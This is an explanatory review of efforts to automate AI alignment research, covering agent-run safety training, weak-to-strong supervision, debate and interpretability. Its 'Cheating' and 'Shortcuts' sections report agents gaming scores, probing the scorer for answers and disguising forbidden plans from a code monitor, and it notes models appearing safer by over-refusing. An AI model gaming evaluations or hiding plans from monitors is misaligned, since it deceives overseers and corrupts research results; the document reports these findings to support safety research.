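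Wehner uses "evaluations" to mean only tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The LessWrong author also includes tests of what a model is inclined to do, which are harder to check. The two also define automation differently. Wehner is looking for a tenfold speedup, which evaluations could reach with people still designing the tests. The LessWrong author imagines an AI with superhuman coding and reasoning that runs the whole process with few or no people, and expects designing new tests to be the hardest part because models are not very good at novel ideas. Agents could therefore speed up evaluations early but still take a long time to be able to do them alone.

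Wehner rates feedback in interpretability at 3.9 out of 10, while the LessWrong post rates it 5 out of 5. The post is mainly referring to techniques such as steering, where a researcher changes a model's internal activity and can see straight away whether its output changes. But it says that novel methods would probably still need human insight. Hobbhahn draws a similar split within interpretability, which a single rating for the field can't capture.

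On scalable oversight, they differ more about incentives. Both consider its feedback middling, but the LessWrong author gives it full marks for incentive, arguing that companies need good oversight before they can safely automate anything else. Wehner gives it 4 out of 10. The LessWrong author originally ranked interpretability first, but changed the order after reading more of Anthropic's research. By points alone, interpretability would still be first, with nine out of ten to scalable oversight's eight. Evaluations get six points, the same as the two fields directly above them, so the ranking overstates how far behind they are.

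One reader doubted that some fields will be automated before others. The reader argued that agents already have enough technical knowledge for every field and lack only the general ability to do exploratory research, so all the fields will be automated together once agents acquire it. The author replied that agents will learn some research skills, such as writing code, before others, so the fields that rely most on those skills will be automated first.

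### What researchers report

Surveys of researchers have not settled the matter, because they tend to ask about AI research as a whole. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI to get very good at programming first and then gradually become able to do research by itself. One company scientist thought a model that was really good at coding would already be almost very good at machine learning research. That would be true of a field limited by labour but is much less plausible for alignment theory, and the interviews did not cover the safety agendas one by one. The participants were also a small share of the 182 researchers invited, and the team found some of them by searching for papers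 on self-improving AI.

METR (2026) surveyed a larger group of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much more value they were creating with AI, which differs from how much faster they were working, because people with AI may take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR describes its respondents by job, such as software engineer or academic, not by research agenda. Wehner suggests interviewing researchers in each area about the tasks they did last week and which of these an AI could have helped with. He has done one trial interview.

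Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, who works on automating safety research, argues that it has already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research. His examples are Anthropic's work on weak supervisors and Claudini, a project in which agents discovered new algorithms for attacking language models. These are real successes in areas where Hobbhahn and Wehner might have expected progress to come later. But both problems came with a score, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of safety research. The comparison may also understate progress in automated capabilities research, since a company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason not to publish it.

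### How an agenda moves from one group to the other

David Demitri Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) divides research tasks more finely than into labour and insight. Well-specified technical tasks, such as running an existing set of tests on a new model, are the easiest to automate. In March 2026, he expected agents to do nearly all of these within six to twelve months. Open-ended technical work, such as designing a new evaluation for flattery, is harder. Formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a precise, answerable question, is harder still. He expects strategic judgement, such as deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, to take longest to automate.

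Africa thinks that most of his team's agendas are stuck on formalisation, and three out of five report that they have not yet found the right precise questions. One of his examples is "deceptive alignment". Before engineers can build a test for it, somebody has to define it precisely enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing. Agents can suggest twenty definitions, but he does not expect them to know which one captures the concern. He guesses that their suggestions might roughly double the speed of this work, and he expects no dramatic change within 18 months. He admits that his evidence on formalisation is thin, and he knows of no good benchmark for it.

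If he is right, insight and labour often limit the same agenda at different times. Researchers need insight to find a precise question, and then they may have months of experiments that agents can run. This would explain why Hobbhahn saw scalable oversight as limited by insight in 2025, yet Anthropic's agents had plenty to do on it a year later.

It also means people can prepare work for agents in advance. Hobbhahn suggests that in fields where he expects automation to have a strong effect, researchers should spend a meaningful part of their time writing detailed project proposals instead of carrying them out. He thinks this suits work that divides into parallel projects better than work in which each step depends on the last. Wehner makes a similar recommendation and adds that safety researchers should turn more of their problems into ones that can be scored.

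He proposes doing this partly by building more model organisms, since their known flaws give researchers something to score an agent's detection method against. For the same reason, the LessWrong ranking gives model organisms four out of five for feedback. But Hobbhahn counts them among the insight-limited fields, so agents might have plenty of detection work and still depend on people to think of flaws worth building into models.

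## Can agents find better safety training by optimising a score?

Safety training takes people a lot of time. A researcher who wants a model to flatter its users less has to think of a method, train the model, test it, check that it hasn't become worse at other things, and start again. Where a failure has a public benchmark, an agent can check on its own whether an attempt helped. Chen and colleagues had agents run this whole cycle for ten failures.

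Chen, Wen and Kirchner have made their claims more cautious since *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* first appeared in August 2026. They have dropped "Reliably" from the title and specified that the failures are "well-characterized". They first wrote that the agents' methods preserved the models' general abilities, but now write that the methods "largely" preserve them. They also now call the human researchers' competing methods "one-shot" in the abstract, a qualification that was originally only in the body of the paper. The headline numbers have not changed.

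### How the loop works

A run begins with four agents that search the literature, each covering a different area, such as general methods of safety training or the causes of the particular failure. They write up every method they find as a short recipe that another agent could follow. All the agents can read and extend this survey for the rest of the run.

Five AARs, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the failure in parallel. Their briefing defines the failure, names the benchmarks and lists the model's current scores, but contains none of the test questions. Each AAR repeats these steps:

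1. It reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper explaining the method, the training data and the settings. It has to do this before training, so that it can't invent a justification to fit the result.
3. One monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code for forbidden shortcuts. Another checks that the code does what the paper describes.
4. The AAR trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, the kind of chip used for training AI models.
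5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model. The score goes on a shared leaderboard and the code on a forum, where the other AARs can build on it.

The AARs are not allowed to use any benchmark data or to train the model on answers written by Claude or any larger model. Without the second rule, an AAR could teach a small model to imitate Claude. That would be of little use to a company trying to align its most capable model, which would have no better model to imitate.

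Each attempt starts in a fresh session, and the AAR keeps a file of what it has already tried. A run ends after 48 hours or when the scores stop improving.

### How an attempt is scored

Each failure has three to five benchmarks that the agents try to improve. For each benchmark *b*, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training has closed:

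$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The best possible score is always 1. On a hallucination benchmark, for example, the original model scored 0.577. If training raised this to 0.80, it would close 0.223 of the 0.423 gap, or about 53%. A closed fraction of 0 means no improvement, and a negative fraction means the model got worse.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the *n* closed fractions,

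$$S=\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n}c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. Its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero, because the three scores are multiplied together and one of them is zero. If it closed 5% of the gap on the third benchmark, the geometric mean would be about 32%. A method that closed 50% on all three would score higher, at 50%. An agent therefore gains most by working on whichever benchmark has improved least.

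The results for sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, show how much a poor result on one benchmark can lower the overall score. The best method closed about 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but scored only 26% overall. Since there were three benchmarks, this implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

### Results for the ten failures

For each failure, the agents found a method that improved results on every benchmark. The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed and the relative size of the larger model that Chen and colleagues later tried it on.

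| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 1.8× |
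| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | 2× |
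| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 2× |

We can't use these percentages to rank the failures by difficulty, because each failure had its own benchmarks and often its own model. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room for improvement. All the models were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On reward hacking, where the figure was 96%, the agents came close to the maximum score on a particular set of tests with a small model. They needed only 44 attempts, compared with 221 for sycophancy.

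### Whether the fixes carry over

An agent that optimises a score may find a method that works only on the tests used to compute it. To check for this, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. Each hidden benchmark had to involve the same underlying fault in a different setting. For example, the visible benchmarks for prompt injection used text prompts, while the hidden one tested the model as an agent with tools. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

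Chen and colleagues also used Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one model audits another. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented a new scenario and talked to the model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rated the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (best) to 10. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than the original model for almost every failure and conversation length. The audits are a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, which they had already used to choose among the leading methods.

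The size of the improvement varied a lot, however. In three-turn audits, the winning method for prompt injection cut the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The winning method for deception cut it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way. Yet the two methods had done about equally well on their benchmarks, where the deception method closed 82% of the gap.

The audits also raise doubts about how useful the later stages of optimisation were. For these two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. A middling deception method rated 5.4, no worse than the winner, and a middling prompt injection method rated 2.5. They suggest that the benchmarks may stop providing useful feedback, that small models trained for half an hour may not be able to get much safer, or that the gains may continue too slowly to detect. They audited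 only four methods per failure, so they can't tell which explanation is right. At the bottom of the leaderboard, one deception method improved the benchmark scores slightly but left the model with a worse audit rating than it had before training.

Chen and colleagues ran the same training programs on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had practised on. The gains held up on both the hidden benchmarks and the audits. This shows that the methods did not depend on quirks of the original model, though even the largest model tested was small, at 14 billion parameters.

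Having several benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, each optimising a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but on benchmarks the team had not seen, the winning methods made almost no difference on average.

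When an agent is making training code run faster, a timer and some correctness checks are enough to score its work. An agent can optimise safety training just as mechanically, but people first have to build a set of tests broad enough that improving all of them requires a real change in behaviour. For each benchmark they considered, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 of the model's responses to check that it measured the right thing.

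### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea, trained the model with it three times and scored the results.

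The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the people.

The AARs were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. A full 48-hour run with five AARs would therefore cost up to about $960, excluding the GPUs and the monitors, while having a researcher spend eight hours on one idea would cost up to $1,200.

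Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between agents and researchers, mainly because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. This is a severe handicap because an idea that improves two benchmarks but leaves a third unchanged scores zero. An agent can see which benchmark is responsible and try again. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, so the agents overtook them with their first acceptable method that scored above zero. Excluding the three failures where no acceptable human idea scored above zero, the agents' average time to overtake the researchers rises to 8.6 hours.

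The agents needed 14.5 hours on jailbreaks and 9.7 on deception, so their early attempts to fix these failures were worse than the best idea from people who had only one try. The agents won by trying many methods and learning from the scores. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show that their ideas are better.

The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Suppose 150 methods each truly closed 50% of the gap, but measurement error typically moved each score up or down by five points. The highest score would then be around 63% by luck alone. The human scores had much less of this bias, because there were at most seven ideas per failure and each score came from three training runs. Luck can't explain the agents' whole advantage, since the winning methods also did well on tests that weren't used for the leaderboard, but the exact margins deserve little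 weight.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on which results are averaged. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help the agents by suggesting a promising direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea had similar results to 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. In a further experiment on jailbreaks, they gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. The team explored more widely at first, but the extra variety had disappeared after about 20 attempts. Every run began with a survey of research that people had done, so these results don't show that human ideas are useless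 to agents.

### Methods from the literature

The agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on work from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

On deception, the best agent and the best human researcher had nearly the same idea. Both noticed that the model stated facts correctly when asked plainly but contradicted them under pressure, and both trained it to give its plain answer in either case. The agent's main refinement was to use pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true or false. The model then had to learn to correct falsehoods, because contradicting every prompt would fail half the time. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model gave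 in to pressure.

In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that an AI judge did not consider surprising enough. The agents produced more novel methods that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. The agents may therefore miss some good methods because they are usually conservative, though two runs are too few to show how often.

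The agents gained more from being free to change how the model learned than from being free to choose its data. When Chen and colleagues only let them train the model to imitate example answers, the agents closed at most 6% of the sycophancy gap, whatever data they used. Also letting them train the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself raised this to about 19%. With no restrictions, they closed 26%. The experiment tested only one failure, sycophancy, with one run per condition, but it suggests that an agent limited to writing training examples would miss much of the possible improvement.

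### Losses in other abilities

Safety training can make a model less useful, so Chen and colleagues tested every attempt on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs. They fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in the runs on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points in the reward hacking run and 5 in the social bias run.

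These methods passed because the check was designed to catch only large losses. A model failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 test questions, each interval extends about six points either side of the score, so the two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in abilities but can't show that they are unchanged.

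Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten together almost certainly are not. If training had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The runs used only five different starting models, so they are not fully independent and the true odds are less extreme. Even so, the most likely explanation is that the fixes made the models somewhat worse at doing what users ask. Comparing the two models' answers question by question, or using more questions, would detect smaller losses.

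A model can also appear safer by refusing more requests. This had a large effect in two longer experiments, in which twelve AARs spent a week on each of two bigger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The AARs tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, and this time Petri audits supplied the score. Chen and colleagues rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original did. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted attempt scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. A score of 20 means roughly that the model moved a fifth of the way to the ideal on every harm. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 refused too many harmless requests.

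Reducing one harm often made another slightly worse, but only two of the 340 attempts on that model made any harm significantly worse. The agents mainly struggled to make the model safer without making it less willing to help. These experiments used Petri's audits as the score, so the audits could not also test the result independently.

### Cheating

After the main runs, Chen and colleagues had AI monitors read the record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent made training data that copied the format of a benchmark. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts involved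 more than one of these.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The hidden benchmark also limits what an agent can gain this way, because a lucky score on the visible tests does not raise the model's score on the hidden one.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors found. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspicious case, and the agents ran on the same model. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

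### Conditions the agents did not face

Researchers already knew how to provoke and score all ten failures. An agent has nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The main experiments also relied on fast feedback, with half an hour of training per attempt. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and Chen and colleagues warn that progress on those could be slower than progress in capabilities. In an early experiment on a far more capable model, they had Claude Sonnet 5 create safety training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, but again they measured only failures they had chosen in advance.

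They also did not test how long the fixes last. Developers often train a model extensively by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as coding. If a model learned to stop deceiving users and then spent weeks being rewarded for finishing tasks by any means, it might start deceiving them again. An agent could test this too, but each attempt would take much longer than 30 minutes.

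## Can agents do research on supervising stronger models?

Safety training depends on people being able to recognise bad behaviour. They can see when an answer flatters them, but if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, they may not be able to tell whether it does what they wanted. If they train the model on their judgements anyway, it may learn their mistakes. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise models whose work people can't reliably judge on their own. The problem is hard to study because researchers who can't tell which answers are right also can't tell whether an oversight method has worked.

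One solution is to use a small model to stand in for the people and a larger model for the system they have to supervise. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can measure how well the supervision works. They call this weak-to-strong supervision, and the basic design comes from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues.

### Scoring a weak teacher

An experiment of this kind has four steps:

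1. Researchers train the weak model on correct answers. It still makes many mistakes.
2. The weak model, now the teacher, answers a new set of questions.
3. The strong model, or student, trains on the teacher's answers without seeing the correct ones.
4. A second copy of the strong model trains on the correct answers, which shows how well the student could have done.

The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR),

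$$\text{PGR}=\frac{P_{\text{method}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}}-P_{\text{weak}}}$$

where the three *P*s are the test results of the student, the teacher and the correctly trained copy. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the correctly trained copy gets 80%. If a new training method brings the student to 75%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

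A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining. The teacher's answers may be enough to show the student what the task is, even though many are wrong. A good method brings out what the student learned in pretraining without training it to repeat the teacher's errors.

### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving this problem to nine AARs running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. Both models had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Each training run took less than two hours.

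The AARs worked separately but shared their findings and code. They could not see the correct answers. When an AAR had a new method, it sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. The AARs chose their own steps, because in earlier trials a fixed workflow had made them rush into full experiments before testing whether an idea was plausible.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The AARs reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000.

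The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is very large, but the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the AARs could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they also spent only about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the AARs' total. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, those hours would have cost about $17,000, so the agents were no cheaper overall. The agents' main advantage is that a laboratory can start another hundred of them whenever it likes. Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

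### What the agents came up with

One of the simpler methods had a PGR of 0.68, about three times the researchers' best. It works like this:

1. The teacher judges every pair of replies, and the program records how confident it was each time.
2. The student trains on the half of the pairs where the teacher was most confident, going through them twice.
3. The student then goes through all the pairs three times, with a learning rate half as high, so that each example changes it less.

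The teacher is more likely to be right when it is confident, so the student first learns from examples with relatively few errors. The lower learning rate then lets the student learn from the remaining examples without their errors undoing what it has already learned.

A person could easily have thought of this, but some of the other methods were more elaborate. One with a PGR of 0.93 relied on the fact that a preference between two replies shouldn't depend on which comes first. Part of its training pushed the student towards confident verdicts that stayed the same when the replies were swapped. The method could check this without knowing which reply was better.

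The AARs succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that trying very many ideas may make up for lacking good intuitions about which will work. The researchers could still understand the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This fits Leike's view that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. But Wen and colleagues don't expect checking to stay this easy. They expect some methods to become hard for people to verify if agents optimise only for the score.

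### Do the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues tested two of the AARs' methods from the chat task on two new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging computer programs. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

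Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and preference data. The method measures how strongly the untrained model prefers one of two replies and uses this to correct the teacher's judgements. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is small enough to be noise. On Anthropic's data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they asked for the preferences in the wrong way, since they made the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

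Anthropic's summary calls this the AARs' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. If they are right, the 0.97 method has not been tried at that scale. One failed trial of one method is weak evidence either way, but there is a more general reason to expect problems at that scale. The AARs tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given, and working with small models also affected which ideas looked good. For example, methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small student, though they might work on a more capable one.

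### Shortcuts and the shift towards evaluation

The AARs also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it had the student choose that and ignore the teacher. On code, AARs ran the programs to see whether they worked, which avoids the question of how to learn from a weak teacher. Others exploited the scoring server, for instance by training many copies of a student with different random seeds and keeping whichever scored best. Some worked out a few of the correct answers by changing their predictions and watching how the score moved.

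Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these loopholes, and when they closed one, the AARs found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that exploited the loopholes.

Even without deliberate cheating, the AARs partly tuned their methods to the test because they had unlimited submissions, so 0.97 is probably too high. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence. Each task also had test questions that were harder than the training questions or came from a different source, but these were not enough to expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns often held in both sets of questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

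They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, writes that designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and that for automation it belongs with conceptual work. If he is right, agents are taking over the experiments and leaving people with the kind of work that Carlsmith worries most about automating. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a benchmark proposal, similarly lists whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models among the questions that are hard to turn into a number. The trial on Sonnet 4 ran into this question.

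### Do agents need people to point them in different directions?

In the main experiment, each AAR began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine without suggestions. Its members soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. They progressed much more slowly but still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR.

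Chen and colleagues found in August that starting from researchers' ideas did not help their agents. This conflicts less with the April result than it seems to, because most of the August runs compared one person's detailed idea with letting the agents choose, which doesn't test whether variety helps. When Chen and colleagues did give five agents different ideas, the extra variety soon disappeared, whereas in April it lasted.

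Vague suggestions may also be more useful than detailed ones. In early trials for the April study, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the AARs did much worse with these than with vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and agents that committed to them wasted time.

The survey of published methods also gave the August agents many starting points. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Neither this result nor the April one is firm, because this was a single run and the April comparison used only one team of each kind. Together they suggest that agents benefit from being pushed to try different approaches but don't need people to work out the details.

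### When nobody knows the correct answers

To calculate PGR, researchers need the correct answers both to train the comparison copy and to mark the test. If a model does work that people can't check, nobody has those answers. Agents would have to develop methods on questions people can answer, and a laboratory would then have to trust those methods on questions people can't. The second AAR method worked on chat and mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues found this because they could mark the code answers.

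A small model's mistakes may also differ from people's. The three-step method above works only if the teacher is more often right when it is confident. Nineteenth-century physicists were confident about the aether, and a student trained first on their most confident judgements would have learned to believe in it. Methods that rely on the student's own opinions avoid this problem, but they assume that those opinions are honest, which is reasonable for a small Qwen model but not for a system that might be scheming.

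Chen and colleagues came slightly closer to the real situation by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment measure based on Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were nearly equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

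Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as how well a model has planned a research project. Carlsmith thinks automated experiments on oversight could greatly help automate the rest of alignment research. This would make oversight research unusually valuable to automate, provided the methods still work where nobody can calculate a PGR.

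### Research on debate

Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate, another approach to scalable oversight, in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person decides who has won. OpenAI explains that the argument can narrow to simpler and simpler factual disputes until it reaches one that the person can judge directly. Someone who couldn't check a whole research project might still be able to check the one calculation the debaters disagree on.

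There is much less evidence about how far agents can automate research on debate, but some of that research can also be scored. The experiment in *debate with self play best of n optimization* tests whether a system that gets better at winning debates also gives more correct answers. It uses tasks with checkable answers because if debate doesn't help there, it almost certainly won't help on fuzzy tasks. An agent could change the debate rules, rerun the experiment and compare the scores, much as the AARs did with training methods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) provides software for such comparisons.

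People would first have to make sure that the score was worth optimising. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that machine-generated answer labels were often wrong. It corrected one dataset and abandoned three others because of bad answers. Several more caused trouble because the models already did about as well as the labels allowed. An agent working with faulty labels might discover rules that lead the judge to the wrong answer.

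*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points to a different weakness. Most positive results on debate come from experiments that put the judge at an artificial disadvantage by withholding reference material, such as a text that the debaters have read. An agent could improve the score by finding debate rules that get more of the text across to the judge, but those rules might not help a person who has all the material and can't follow the reasoning.

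Some research on debate relies on proof instead of scores. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) designs debate rules with a mathematical worst-case guarantee. Such a proof can cover questions whose answers nobody knows, as long as real debaters and judges behave as it assumes. Practical experience can't yet show whether they do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Researchers working on these protocols therefore lack the feedback from everyday use that quickly exposes a bad coding model.

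## How much of interpretability can be automated?

Debate and weak-to-strong training work with a model's outputs, while interpretability researchers study the numbers inside it. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. The model's next word depends on these activations. If people could interpret activations reliably, they could check what a model was doing without trusting its answers.

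Agents have got much further with some parts of interpretability than with others. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or legal language, and label them in words. They also trace circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. They test an explanation by changing something inside the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Then they decide what the findings mean for the model as a whole, for instance whether it has a hidden objective. These tasks are so different that it is unsurprising that Wehner and the LessWrong author disagreed about how good the field's feedback is.

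### Finding and labelling features

A single neuron, one of the numbers in a layer, usually takes part in many features, so looking at neurons one at a time reveals little. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead, a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a candidate feature. Training an SAE needs no human help, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the patterns may not make sense to people. Somebody still has to work out what each pattern responds to, and there can be millions of patterns for a large model.

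In 2023 OpenAI automated this labelling for neurons in GPT-2, and researchers later applied the method to SAE features. It works like this:

1. A program collects the passages in which the feature is most active.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short label.
3. Another model reads the label and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active.
4. The program compares the predictions with the real activations. The closer they are, the higher the label's score.

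Current versions are similar. *C²R* (2026) used a model to write each label from 15 text samples, and GPT-5-mini then used the label to predict whether the feature would respond to 15 new samples. GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators 97.3% of the time. Labelling therefore suits agents very well, because they can label and score thousands of features without waiting for a person.

A label can score highly without being faithful to what the feature does. If every test passage about Texas is also about oil, the labels "Texas" and "oil" would score equally well, though at most one is right, and the wrong one would fail on passages about Texan music. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this weakness in 2023.

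*DECODE* (2026) discusses a related problem called feature absorption. A feature might respond to every American state except Texas because a separate feature responds to Texas instead. The label "American states" would look correct, and a method that scores features one at a time would miss the exception. Anyone using the feature to detect mentions of states would also miss Texas.

The scores also depend on how researchers calculate them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in labelling scores to pipeline choices, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies structural shortcuts in the data used to evaluate explanations. An agent that optimised such a score could exploit the pipeline instead of writing better labels.

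### Tracing circuits and testing explanations

Changing the model is a stronger test of an explanation than predicting its activations. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers thought the model first identified Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with a California one, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer probably would not have changed to Sacramento if their explanation had been wrong. The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the new answer came from the model itself. The analysis took a great deal of human effort for a single prompt.

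Researchers have automated part of this work. ACDC, a method from 2023, searches for circuits by disrupting the connections between a model's components and discarding those that hardly affect the answer. Later methods estimate how much each connection matters, which is faster. These methods find the circuit but leave people to explain what its parts do, according to Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*

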